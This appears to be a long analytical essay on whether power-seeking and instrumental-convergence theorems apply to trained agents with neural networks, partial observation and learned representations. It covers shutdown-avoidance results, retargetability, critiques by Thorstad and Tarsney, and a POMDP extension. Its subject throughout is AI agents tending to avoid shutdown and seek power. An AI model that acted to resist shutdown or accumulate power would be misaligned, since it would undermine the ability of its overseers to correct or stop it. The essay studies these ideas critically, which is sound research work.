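# Do power-seeking theorems apply to agents with neural networks, partial observation and learned state representations?

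## What the power-seeking theorems say and what they assume

Power-seeking theorems are results about reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by receiving numerical rewards. They grew out of an informal argument by Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) that agents with very different goals would have reason to want some of the same things, such as staying switched on and having resources, because those things help with almost any goal. This idea is called instrumental convergence. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) turned part of it into theorems, proving that in certain environments most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive and keep options open.

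The theorems are about ideal agents in finite, fully observed worlds. Trained robots and language models observe only part of their surroundings, run on neural networks and rarely act optimally. Whether a theorem still applies to such an agent depends on what its proof assumes, as a very small example can show.

### Three outcomes, six reward functions

An agent can go left or right. If it goes left, it shuts down permanently. If it goes right, it then chooses between two rooms, A and B, and stays in the one it picks. The three outcomes have rewards of 10, 5 and 0, in one of six possible orders.

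| Shutdown | Room A | Room B | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | right |

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a Pac-Man example with three outcomes: a ghost that kills Pac-Man, a cherry and an apple. Going right is best under four of the six possible preference orderings of these outcomes.

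The result comes from counting reward functions, not from any value the set-up gives to survival itself. In the first row, shutdown has the 10. If we swap its reward with that of either room A or room B, the agent should go right instead. The same swaps in the second row produce two more rows that favour going right. So each reward function that favours shutdown can be matched with two that favour survival. The theorems generalise this swapping argument.

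An agent whose reward function is the first row still goes left and shuts down. The four-in-six figure describes the whole collection of reward functions, so using it to predict what a particular agent will do also requires an assumption about how that agent got its reward function.

### The model behind the theorems

The 2021 theorems use a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, and they depend only on the current state and the chosen action. The agent sees the full state. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The reward function R assigns a number to each state.

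Later rewards usually count for less: a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is the expected sum of its discounted rewards. The optimal value V* is the largest value that any policy achieves, and a policy is optimal if it achieves V* from every state.

The discount rate affects which action is best even in the three-outcome example. Suppose the start and the junction carry no reward. Going left earns the shutdown reward from the next step onwards. Going right earns a room's reward one step later, because the agent has to pass the junction first. The agent therefore compares the shutdown reward with γ times the better room's reward. In the order 5, 10, 0 and with γ = 0.9, it compares 5 with 9 and goes right. With γ = 0.4, it compares 5 with 4 and goes left. Going left is then best in four of the six orders, instead of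 two.

Researchers remove the effect of such delays by letting γ approach 1 and ranking policies by average reward per step over an endless run. The ranking then depends only on where the agent finally settles. The figure of four in six applies to this case and to any discount rate above one half.

### POWER, and what "most" means

A policy's state visit distribution records how much discounted time the agent spends in each state. With γ = 0.9, going left gives 1 unit at the start and 9 at shutdown. Going right and entering room A gives 1 unit at the start, 0.9 at the junction and 8.1 in the room. Each distribution adds up to 10. The visit distribution is f = Σ γ^t e(s_t), where e(s_t) is a list with a 1 for the state occupied at time t and a 0 for every other state. If the policy or the environment is random, f is the expected value of this sum. The policy's value is f · R, which multiplies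 the discounted time in each state by that state's reward and adds the results.

This turns the agent's options into a set of vectors. Turner and colleagues write F(s) for the set of all visit distributions the agent can produce from state s. Changing the reward function doesn't change F(s), only which of its members is best.

Their measure of a state's power, written POWER in capitals, is the average optimal value obtainable from it. The average runs over a distribution D of reward functions:

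POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward of the current state, which the agent collects whatever it does next. The factor in front keeps the quantity finite as γ approaches 1. If D gives the six orders equal probability, shutdown has a POWER of 5, the average of 10, 5 and 0. The junction has a POWER of about 8.3, because the agent there takes the better of two rooms. The start's POWER rises to 10 as γ approaches 1, because the agent can always reach the best outcome from there.

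An action seeks POWER relative to an alternative if it leads to states with higher expected POWER. Such an action can still be suboptimal for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues give an environment in which one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, when rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The action leading to the higher-POWER state is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour. Theorems about POWER and theorems about optimal actions therefore need separate proofs.

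"Most" also has an exact meaning, defined using orbits. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions obtained by permuting its rewards among the states. The table above shows an orbit of six reward functions, obtained by permuting only the three outcomes. Turner and colleagues write f₁ ≥most f₂ when, in every orbit, at least as many members make f₁ larger than f₂ as make it smaller. They apply the same definition to distributions over reward functions, permuting the states a distribution refers to.

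The result holds in every orbit, even when the starting set of reward values is unusual, but it guarantees only a tie or better. The two-to-one majority in the table comes from having two rooms, and Turner and Tadepalli later proved a general version with such multiples. The definition counts every member of an orbit equally, regardless of how likely a real developer would be to pick it.

### The main results

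The theorems compare sets of options by whether one contains a copy of another. Set A contains a copy of set B if swapping some state labels turns B into a subset of A. The labels must swap in pairs, so that applying the same swap twice restores the original.

Proposition 6.9 in the 2021 paper is about keeping options open at any discount rate. Write F(s | a) for the visit distributions available from s if the agent takes action a there, and P(s, a, γ) for the probability that a is optimal at s when D supplies the reward function. Then:

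If F(s | a) contains a copy of F(s | a′), then P(s, a, γ) ≥most P(s, a′, γ) for every γ from 0 to 1.

This result requires that, from s, the agent can reach the states that a and a′ lead to only by taking those actions or equivalent ones. Under a different condition, that the agent cannot return to s after taking a′, the proposition also shows that a tends to lead to states with more POWER than a′ does.

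The three-outcome example does not satisfy proposition 6.9 as it stands. Going left puts the agent in its final state after one step and going right takes two, so no relabelling makes the visit distributions match. Adding a one-step corridor on the left would fix this. Swapping the corridor with the junction and shutdown with room A would then turn the left-hand option into one of the two right-hand options, and going right would be better in four of the six orders at every discount rate above zero.

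This condition is easy to overlook. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), a philosophical critique that restates the model clearly, discusses an environment from the 2021 paper with a left room, a right room and a shutdown state. The right room contains a copy of the left room's options, so the proposition favours right over left at all discount rates. Thorstad also says that it favours both rooms over shutdown at all discount rates, but that does not follow, for the same timing reason. The general result for shutdown concerns average reward.

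Theorem 6.13 covers average reward. Its objects are recurrent state distributions, which record the share of time that an agent spends in each state in the long run. A final state where the agent stays for ever is the simplest case, and a loop that the agent walks round and round is another. Let RSD(s) be the set of these distributions that the agent can bring about from s, and let D₁ and D₂ be two subsets of it. Then:

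If D₁ contains a copy of D₂, then P(D₁, average) ≥most P(D₂, average).

Here P(D₁, average) is the probability that some average-optimal policy ends up in D₁. The side condition is that the long-run options in D₁ and D₂ share no states with any other long-run option that is the single best choice for some reward function. In the example, D₁ holds the two rooms and D₂ holds shutdown. Swapping shutdown with room A gives the copy of D₂ in D₁. No other options remain, so the side condition holds and the theorem applies without the extra corridor.

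Corollary 6.14 follows for any single state x in which an agent can remain for ever, provided that the agent could end up staying in some other state instead:

P(RSD(s) without x, average) ≥most P(x alone, average).

So average-optimal agents tend not to stay forever in any given state, though they may pass through it. For example, a robot may stop in the middle of a room and later move on. An agent cannot leave a terminal state, however, so tending not to stay there forever means tending not to enter it. Since designers of MDPs often represent shutdown as a terminal state, Turner and colleagues concluded that average-optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown in many such models.

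The video game Pac-Man, with its usual rules of movement but without its score, illustrates the theorems. A ghost stands to the player's left. Going left kills the player and leads to a single "game over" state, while the other directions keep thousands of long-run options within reach. By corollary 6.14, going left tends not to be average-optimal. Most of the reward functions this result covers do not resemble the game's real score. Some would reward an arbitrary arrangement of pellets and ghosts, but the player must survive the next move to reach it.

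### What the proofs assume

The theorems assume a finite number of states. Their proofs permute a finite list of states and count the results. With infinitely many states, "at least as many" would need a new definition.

The agent observes the full state, so its policy can respond to every difference between states that affects its rewards. In the three-outcome example, it knows where it is, which way leads to shutdown and which room holds the 10.

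The theorems assume that the policy is exactly optimal. They describe which action is best for a reward function, so they describe an agent's behaviour only if the agent finds the best action. Turner and colleagues define a version of POWER for agents that are not optimal, but the results above are all about optimal policies.

Every permutation of the rewards is allowed and has the same weight. Of the assumptions, this one least resembles engineering practice. If developers only ever wrote reward functions that gave shutdown the 10, the agent would go left under both of the functions they might write, and they would never write the four that favour going right. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may be hard to specify one that does not reward bad forms of power-seeking, which is plausible, but they do not prove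 it.

Thorstad challenges the same assumption in another way. His thought experiment replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the options in the rooms, and the theorems then imply that going there tends to be optimal. The same effect appears in the three-outcome example if three separate sleeping states replace the one shutdown state on the left. When all five outcomes have different rewards, the best outcome lies on the left in three fifths of the orbit, although the machine does nothing useful in any of the sleeping states.

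If we accept that result, a designer could make agents safe by offering them a big enough Dreamland. Thorstad is more sympathetic to the reply that a sophisticated agent would value all the sleeping states alike. That seems right for any agent whose goals concern the world outside Dreamland. But this reply rules out some permutations of rewards. Anyone who gives it can no longer infer much from the fact that shutdown is one state and survival leads to many, because that count depends on which states the modeller chose to distinguish.

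The theorems also require a specific symmetry in the environment. Turner and colleagues note that irregular randomness in the transitions can make theorem 6.13 hard to apply, because two sets of long-run options may then be nearly alike without one containing an exact copy of the other. They left such "almost similar" sets to future work.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" states that its results "only apply to optimal policies in finite MDPs", whereas most real tasks are partially observable and learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments. Turner et al. still expected the key conclusions to generalise, partly because the field works to bring learned policies closer to optimal ones. They also conjectured that for γ close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Neither the expectation nor the conjecture is a theorem, and the paper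 states that its results do not prove that superintelligent AI agents will seek power.

A later version of *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) added a warning that optimal policies can differ in kind from the policies that agents learn. In May 2023 Alexander Turner, the lead author, put a note at the top of his own introduction to the theory, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims and "practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that the theorems treat the reward function as the agent's goal, whereas in training, reward is a signal that changes the agent's parameters, and the resulting agent need not pursue reward at all. A proof that most reward functions favour survival would therefore not show what the trained agent favours.

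That is a reason to doubt that the theorems apply, but the theorems themselves still hold. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examined the broader claim in an abstract decision-theoretic framework and found at least some truth in it, though that truth may not help much with prediction. Thorstad questions the step from avoiding shutdown to the catastrophe that people fear. An agent can have reason to stay switched on without having reason to disempower humanity, and the 2021 paper connects the two with its conjecture about resources. Readers who only want to know whether a trained agent will tend to resist shutdown can set that dispute aside, but they still have to consider the agent itself.

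### How trained agents differ

Partial observability means that the agent's observations may not reveal the state. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models this case. If fog covered the rooms in the example, the agent could reach the junction and still not know which room holds the 10.

An agent uses function approximation when it computes its values or actions from shared parameters, as a neural network does, so learning about one state changes its behaviour in others. A tabular agent instead stores a separate entry for every state, so it can learn to go right at one fork and left at another without interference.

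A learned representation is the agent's internal description of its situation, formed during training. It may merge states that the designer distinguishes, or separate states that the designer regards as the same. If the representation did not distinguish room A from shutdown, no reward function could lead the agent to treat them differently.

These three features can occur separately. A chess program, for example, can use a neural network and still see the whole board. But a large agent that works in the open world has all three. A language model that handles someone's email has only partial observations, because it reads the messages but cannot see the sender's intentions or what is happening on the mail server. It also cannot store a separate response for each input, because a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows 10^5000 different texts of only a thousand fragments. Instead, it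 has to compute its responses using the same parameters for every input. In the process, the network turns the text into long lists of numbers whose meaning no engineer specified. Training determined which differences between situations those numbers preserve.

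## Finding the conditions that the proof uses

The four-in-six majority in the three-outcome example needs much less than the 2021 theorems assume. The majority comes from comparing a list of reward functions with a list of choices, which doesn't involve discount rates, transition probabilities or how the agent reached its decision. Going through the comparison step by step shows which assumptions it does need, and so which to check in a trained agent.

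Each reward function here lists the rewards for shutdown, room A and room B, in that order. The functions (10, 5, 0) and (10, 0, 5) favour shutdown. Swapping shutdown's reward with room A's or room B's turns these two into four different reward functions that favour the rooms.

The argument relies on three conditions:

1. The larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one.
2. The permuted reward functions still belong to the set of reward functions under consideration.
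3. The agent's choice follows the permutation, so that when two outcomes swap rewards, they also swap their chances of being the agent's choice.

Breaking any one of these conditions can eliminate the majority. To break the copy condition, suppose that whichever room on the right the agent picks, it ends up in the other one 30% of the time. There are still two options on the right and one on the left. But shutdown, the option on the left, is certain, while the options on the right are gambles, and relabelling outcomes can't turn a certainty into a gamble. With rewards of 10, 5 and 0, the agent still goes right in four of the six orders, because its best gamble is worth 7 when shutdown is worth 5. With rewards of 10, 8 and 0, it goes right in only two, because the best gamble is still worth 7 when shutdown is worth 8.

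The set of allowed rewards matters just as much. If the developers never give shutdown the lowest reward, only four of the six orders remain, and the agent goes left in two and right in two.

Finally, suppose the designers add a bonus of 6 for going left, and the bonus stays with that action when the rewards are swapped. Under (5, 10, 0), going left to shutdown is now worth 11 and going right is worth 10, so the agent shuts down. It goes right only in the two orders where the reward for shutdown is 0.

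The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The agent with unreliable doors and rewards of 10, 5 and 0 still favours the rooms, even though the copy condition fails. So if a condition fails, the theorem gives no guarantee, and the agent's behaviour has to be worked out separately.

### The retargetability theorem

Turner and Tadepalli turned this counting argument into a theorem about decision-making in general. They replaced the reward function with a parameter θ, which can be anything that influences the decision and can be permuted. S is the smaller set of outcomes, L is the larger one, and f(L | θ) is the probability that the agent ends up with an outcome in L when the parameter is θ. Θ is the set of parameters under consideration.

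Their definition 3.5 calls f retargetable from S to L by n permutations if, for every orbit, there are permutations φ₁ to φₙ with the following properties. Take any θ in the orbit for which S is likelier than L. Then:

- each permuted parameter φᵢ·θ makes L likelier than S;
- each φᵢ·θ belongs to Θ;
- two different permutations never lead to the same parameter, even if they start from different members of the orbit.

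Theorem 3.6 states that if f is retargetable in this sense, then in every orbit at least n times as many parameters favour L as favour S.

The proof starts with k members of an orbit that favour S. Applying φ₁ to them gives k different parameters, since a permutation never maps two parameters to the same one. All k lie in Θ and favour L. Applying φ₂ to the original members gives k more, none of which is among the first k. Applying all n permutations to the original members therefore gives nk different parameters that favour L.

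The factor n depends on the requirement that permuted parameters differ. Turner and Tadepalli show why with a contrived decision rule. In the notation of the example, it shuts down under (10, 5, 0), (5, 0, 10) and (0, 10, 5), and enters a room under the other three orders. Swapping shutdown with either room always changes the decision, so there are two ways to retarget every order that leads to shutdown. These six swaps lead to only three different orders, each reached twice. The orders are therefore split evenly between shutdown and the rooms, although counting swaps would give the rooms a two-to-one majority.

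Definition 3.5 requires only permutations that change the decision, not copies. Copies help prove that such permutations exist, and for a large family of decision rules the proof requires almost nothing else.

### Rules that depend only on expected utility

An outcome lottery is the probability distribution over outcomes that a policy produces. Its expected utility is the average of the outcomes' rewards, weighted by their probabilities. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule "EU-determined" if it depends only on the number of available lotteries and their expected utilities. Such a rule cannot treat a lottery differently because of its label, such as "left".

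Theorem A.13 covers all such rules. Let C be the set of all lotteries available to the agent. If L contains n copies of S, and the swaps that produce these copies leave C as a whole unchanged, then in every orbit at least n times as many members favour L as favour S.

Suppose a rule picks shutdown with probability 0.9 under some reward function, and then swap the rewards of shutdown and room A. The list of expected utilities is the same, except that room A has taken shutdown's place, so the rule picks room A with probability 0.9. Since room A is one of the two rooms, the rooms together have a probability of at least 0.9. The swaps have to leave C unchanged because the rule's choice may depend on all the available options, and a swap that changed them could also change the choice.

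This covers agents that are far from optimal. Turner and Tadepalli work out four rules for the rewards 10, 5 and 0. One picks the best outcome and another picks the worst. A Boltzmann-rational agent picks each outcome with probability proportional to e^(r/T), where r is the outcome's reward and T is a temperature. Raising T makes the choice more random. A satisficer picks at random among outcomes whose reward reaches a threshold, here 3. The last row of the table below adds another rule from their list, which draws two outcomes at random, possibly the same one twice, and takes the better.

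| Rule | Chance of shutdown if its reward is 10 | if 5 | if 0 | Orders favouring the rooms | Orders favouring shutdown | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best outcome | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Worst outcome | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Boltzmann, T = 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | under 0.001 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Satisficer, threshold 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Better of two random draws | 5/9 | 3/9 | 1/9 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

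An agent that always picks the worst outcome favours the rooms in as large a majority of orders as one that always picks the best, although the two never pick the same outcome. Randomness can strengthen this tendency. Above a temperature of about 10.4, the Boltzmann agent favours the rooms in all six orders, because it chooses almost at random and two of the three outcomes are rooms.

Turner and Tadepalli report in a caption that two thirds of the orders strictly favour the larger set (the rooms) under all four of their rules, but their own numbers show this for only three. The fourth rule, the satisficer, strictly favours the rooms in two of the six orders and is equally likely to choose either side in the other four. The theorem still holds because it ignores ties and requires only that at least twice as many orders favour the larger set as the smaller one, and here the counts are two and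 zero. If the satisficer's threshold were 11, no outcome would qualify, all six orders would tie, and the theorem would hold without implying any preference for survival. In general, the theorem guarantees that in at least n/(n + 1) of every orbit, the agent is at least as likely to choose from the larger set as from the smaller one.

The proof doesn't require the agent to be optimal or the environment to be an MDP with rewards on states, as the 2021 theorems did. An outcome can be a state, a whole sequence of events or an item that the agent acquires, as long as the agent's choice determines a lottery over a list of outcomes. Theorem 3.6 doesn't assume a finite environment either. But Turner and Tadepalli write that they "currently do not see how to apply that result" to partially observable environments with infinitely many states, which include many realistic models of a robot or a software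 agent.

### Why each training process needs its own proof

Nothing guarantees that a neural network's choices depend only on expected utility. To apply theorem 3.6 to a trained agent, we therefore have to treat the whole training process as the decision rule. This process takes a reward function from the developers and produces a policy that depends partly on chance. Here f(L | θ) is the probability that training on the reward function θ produces a policy that ends up in L. In Turner and Tadepalli's terms, retargetability is a property of the training process, and seeking power is a property of the policy it produces.

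Some training processes clearly don't meet the proof's conditions. An agent trained to imitate recordings of people going left will go left whatever reward function an engineer writes. Other processes are hard to judge because the learned behaviour depends on the network's starting weights, what the agent happens to try, and which behaviours are easy to learn, as well as on the reward function.

A single swap is fairly simple to test. Suppose training on some reward function leads to shutdown in 90% of runs. Training on the version with shutdown and room A swapped should then lead to room A in at least 90% of runs. If the same holds for every reward function in the orbit, at least as many of them favour the rooms as favour shutdown. Researchers can run this test in a small simulated environment, but for a large language model each entry in the comparison would be a separate, very expensive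 training run.

The result also depends on what the permutation rearranges. Suppose a machine has five buttons, and only one keeps the agent alive. If the permutation rearranges rewards assigned to the buttons themselves, one of the four fatal buttons is best in four fifths of the orbit, so the agent tends to die. If it rearranges rewards assigned to outcomes, and survival leads to many different outcomes, the agent tends to press the button that keeps it alive. Turner and Tadepalli discuss a similar case and consider retargetability over actions less worrying than retargetability over final outcomes, but also less useful in practice.

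Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable, because a method that can teach an agent only one task has little value. They support this with semi-formal analyses of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The argument is plausible for methods that developers use for many tasks. But being able to train an agent to clean either of two rooms does not show that swapping its rewards would make it resist shutdown instead of accepting it. Turner and Tadepalli also suggest that different rewards would give a capable agent different internal goals, and that these goals would lead it to seek power, but they label this as speculation.

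### The dispute over symmetry

Theorem A.13 still requires copies, and people have disputed whether real environments contain them ever since the first theorems appeared. Turner and colleagues stated in 2021 that the necessary symmetries exist in many environments where the agent can be shut down or destroyed.

Critics objected that exact copies are rare in environments with irregular randomness. Even the Pac-Man example depends on the ghosts being predictable. In the original game they follow fixed rules except when they turn blue, and blue ghosts cannot kill the player. If one ghost always moved at random, no policy could reach a particular final arrangement of the board with certainty, because the arrangement includes that ghost's position. Immediate death would still be certain, so the options that keep Pac-Man alive would contain no copy of it. The theorem would not apply, although staying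 alive would be as useful as before.

An environment with almost the right symmetry should almost obey the theorem, and the unreliable doors are an example of what this can mean. Suppose the highest reward is 10, the lowest is 0, and the doors fail with a probability of 1% instead of 30%. When one room is worth 10 and the other 0, trying for the better room is worth 9.9 on average. Most reward assignments in an orbit therefore still favor the rooms unless the middle reward is above 9.9. If the middle reward is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10, about 1% of orbits break the rule, compared with 30% when the doors fail 30% of the time.

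This reply works in the example, but it changes the claim. The theorem covers every orbit, whatever the reward values are, while the approximate version covers most orbits and requires an assumption about which reward values are common. Another reply is to describe the outcomes more coarsely, ignoring the ghost's position. That can restore the copies, but it excludes every reward function that depends on where the ghost is.

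A further objection is that nobody has shown that the environments people care about have the structure the theorems require. The 2021 paper gives examples such as Pac-Man and a robot in a room, but no simple test for other environments, such as a warehouse. An informal rule such as "agents prefer the action that leaves more options" is unreliable. Suppose a driver is in the first of five parking spaces on a one-way street, with the last space at a dead end. Staying in the first space keeps all five within reach. But if another space has the highest reward and the discount rate is close to 1, the driver moves on at once. So the driver gives up the position with the most options in four fifths of the orbit. The 2021 result about final states still holds, since the driver ends up at the dead end in only one fifth of the orbit.

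Defenders of the theorems can answer that shutdown is a favourable case. An agent that is off can do nothing else, so its outcome cannot overlap with those of a running agent, and any single outcome that a running agent can reach with certainty is a copy of the shutdown outcome. This argument is convincing where shutdown is permanent and the surroundings are fairly predictable. But it is about models, and no one has proved that a detailed description of a real workplace, with its people and accidents, contains the copies that the theorem requires.

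### Why a count is not a probability

Thorstad raises an objection that would apply even in a perfectly symmetrical world. An agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them, so what would happen under most permutations is "motivationally inert" and tells us little about how the agent will behave. It would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with permuted values, because an agent that accepts shutdown would then merely be lucky. Thorstad doubts that this is true of intelligent agents that can learn values from reasonably well-chosen training environments.

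His example is a choice between helping an old lady cross the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives someone who prefers robbery, so robbery is the better outcome in half of this small orbit. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, a crime has the highest value in 18 of the 24 possible assignments of the numbers. Yet the two extra crimes hardly make him more likely to commit one, because his values came from his genes and upbringing, not from a random draw from the orbit.

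The three-outcome example shows how strong such a bias has to be. Suppose that training is k times as likely to produce each of the two orders that favour shutdown as each of the four that favour the rooms. The agent then shuts down with probability 2k/(2k + 4), which is one third if k is 1, a half if k is 2, and five sixths if k is 10. With a thousand rooms instead of two, k would have to exceed 1,000 for shutdown to be more likely than not.

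A large number of copies is therefore some reason for concern if developers have little influence over the goals an agent acquires. It is much weaker evidence if training selects for particular goals, because adding outcomes may then not change the agent's chance of misbehaving. Thorstad's street is an example, since k grows there as fast as the number of crimes. Counting permutations can't settle the disagreement, which is about how closely training controls an agent's goals.

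*The Veto Variable* (2026) notes in a review of the formal results that the retargetability theorem covers a wider class of decision rules, but "tends to" still refers to orbits of objectives and not to any fixed agent, so this gap remains. The theorem does change where we can look for evidence, because the permuted parameter can be the reward function used in training. Developers know which reward functions they use and can observe what happens when they change them.

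### Decision trees instead of reward maximisers

Tarsney gets from counts to probabilities differently, by stating the missing assumption explicitly. His agents face a finite decision tree, in which some branches depend on their choices and others on chance. They assign a utility to each of at least three final outcomes and maximise expected utility. Rewards don't accumulate over time, and the environment doesn't have to be an MDP. But the agents are still optimal, which Turner and Tadepalli's don't have to be.

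Tarsney models complete ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing its utilities at random. Every permutation of a set of utilities is equally likely, no region of possible utilities has probability zero, and the agent is almost never indifferent between all outcomes. The equal weighting of permutations is an explicit assumption about probability here, whereas the orbit theorems use it only as a way of counting. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI agents will resemble random draws.

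He then compares four meanings of "more power". Each set of available lotteries is a region in a space of probabilities. A lottery lies in the interior of a region if any slight change to the lottery's probabilities gives another available lottery.

| When one position gives more power than another | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| It offers all the other's lotteries and some more | More likely to choose it |
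| The other's lotteries all lie in its interior | Almost certain to choose it |
| It offers a relabelled version of the other's lotteries and some more | At least as likely to choose it |
| A relabelled version of the other's lotteries lies in its interior | More likely to choose it |

Survival can fall under the first row, which involves no relabelling. A dead agent has only one lottery left, and Tarsney suggests that a surviving agent could roughly obtain the same one by doing nothing. In the three-outcome example, this would be an off switch at the junction. An agent that went right could still shut down later, so if delay did no harm, going right would be at least as good as going left under all six orders. An agent that broke ties at random would go right with probability 5/6. This argument doesn't depend on copies. However, an agent that likes shutdown best is indifferent between going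 left and going right, so any small disadvantage to going right would make it go left.

The third row corresponds to the copy condition, which guarantees only a tie or better. Tarsney shows this with an agent that can go up or down. Going up gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for three outcomes. Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower ones, so going down offers a copy of the upper lottery and an extra option. But the agent goes up whenever it prefers the first outcome to the second and down whenever its preference is reversed, so the extra option doesn't change how often it goes down.

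Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents choose. The proof compares two positions in a case with three outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. In the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving the other two with 1/5 each.

If the rewards are 10, 10 and 0, ruling out the bad outcome is worth 10 and boosting a good one is worth 8. If they are 10, 0 and 0, ruling out a bad outcome is worth 5 and boosting the good one is worth 6. For rewards of 10, m and 0, the agent prefers to rule out an outcome when m is above 10/3 and to boost one when m is below it. The preference is the same for all six orders in the orbit, because both positions are symmetric in the three outcomes. So we can't learn which position agents in general prefer by checking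 one agent's whole orbit. We also need to know whether agents find most outcomes acceptable or care about only a few.

An exception is a position of absolute power, in which the agent can bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser can do better elsewhere, and since expected utility changes smoothly with the available probabilities, nearly absolute power is almost as good. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence may predict a good deal about agents with a realistic chance of such power, but may predict much less about agents in a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things they value.

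## Checking agents that cannot see the full state

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem has no term for what the agent sees. It compares the outcome lotteries that an agent can bring about, so even an agent that sees very little can meet its conditions if those lotteries contain the right copies. Hidden information matters because it changes which lotteries the agent can bring about. For example, an agent that doesn't know which of two doors leads to which room can only choose a lottery over the two rooms.

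### From hidden states to beliefs

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, writes a POMDP as (S, A, Ω, T, O, R, γ, b₀). The states S, actions A, transition probabilities T, rewards R and discount rate γ are the same as in an MDP. The POMDP adds Ω, the set of possible observations, and O(o | s′, a), the probability of observing o after action a leads to state s′. The initial belief b₀ gives the probability of each starting state.

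Since the agent can't see the state, it has to rely on its belief state b, where b(s) is the probability that the hidden state is s, given everything the agent has done and observed. After it takes action a and observes o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum over all states s gives the chance that the action led to s′. Multiplying by O raises the probability of states that make the observation likely. Dividing by P(o | b, a), the overall chance of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. For example, suppose a fair coin lies under a cup. If a sensor that is right 80% of the time reports heads, the agent's belief in heads rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

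The belief state contains everything in the agent's past that helps predict its future, so an optimal agent can base its choices on its belief alone. We can therefore treat the beliefs as the states of a new MDP, which the agent observes fully because it knows its own beliefs.

That seems to make the 2021 theorems apply again, but their proofs permute a finite list of states, and there can be infinitely many beliefs. Even a coin under a cup allows one for each probability of heads between 0 and 1. In some problems the agent can reach only a few beliefs, which would solve this difficulty.

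Rewards are harder to handle because the reward of a belief is an average of hidden-state rewards, Σ b(s) R(s, a), so we can't permute the rewards of beliefs freely. Suppose room A is worth 10 and room B is worth 0, so a belief that gives each room an even chance is worth 5. The proofs would need to swap some of these values, for example so that certainty of A is worth 5 and the even chance is worth 10. That is impossible if B is still worth 0, because the even chance would then be worth 2.5.

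We can still permute the rewards of the hidden outcomes and compare lotteries over those outcomes. It then often doesn't matter that there are infinitely many possible beliefs, because an agent with finitely many actions and observations and a fixed number of steps has finitely many deterministic policies, and each policy produces one lottery. We then have to check whether the lotteries contain copies.

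Real agents also make less than ideal use of their observations. Azizzadenesheli, Yue and Anandkumar (2018), in *Policy Gradient in Partially Observable Environments*, distinguish policies that use the whole history from policies that use only the current observation. An MDP normally has an optimal policy that uses only the current observation, but a POMDP may require memory. Finding the best history-dependent policy is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is finite, so no known method is fast on all large problems. It can be undecidable when the number of steps is infinite. Training methods designed for MDPs can also produce arbitrarily bad policies in POMDPs. The 2021 assumption of an exactly optimal policy is therefore even less realistic under partial observation than in a fully observed environment.

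### A hidden coin and a sensor

This version of the three-outcome example is an illustration, not taken from the literature. The junction now has two unmarked doors, and a fair coin flip determined which one opens into room A and which into room B. The agent can't see the result, but a sensor at the junction reports it correctly with probability q. The sensor is useless at q = 1/2 and perfect at q = 1. The agent stays in whichever room it enters, and γ is close to 1, so the extra step on the right doesn't matter.

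An agent that follows the sensor ends up in the room it wants with probability q and in the other room with probability 1 − q. The three rewards, from highest to lowest, are a, b and c. Going left is best in the two of the six orders where shutdown has reward a, and going right is best in the two where shutdown has reward c. In the other two orders, shutdown has reward b and going right is worth qa + (1 − q)c. Going right is therefore best in four of the six orders if qa + (1 − q)c exceeds b, and in only two if it is less than b.

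We can also draw the three rewards independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The chance that shutdown's reward falls below a value v is then v, so the chance that going right is optimal equals the average value of going right. The better room's reward averages 2/3 and the worse room's averages 1/3, so the chance is 2q/3 + (1 − q)/3 = (1 + q)/3.

| Sensor accuracy q | Orders favouring right, rewards 10, 5, 0 | Orders favouring right, rewards 10, 8, 0 | Chance that right is optimal, uniform rewards |
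|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2, with 2 ties | 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 2 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 4 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 |

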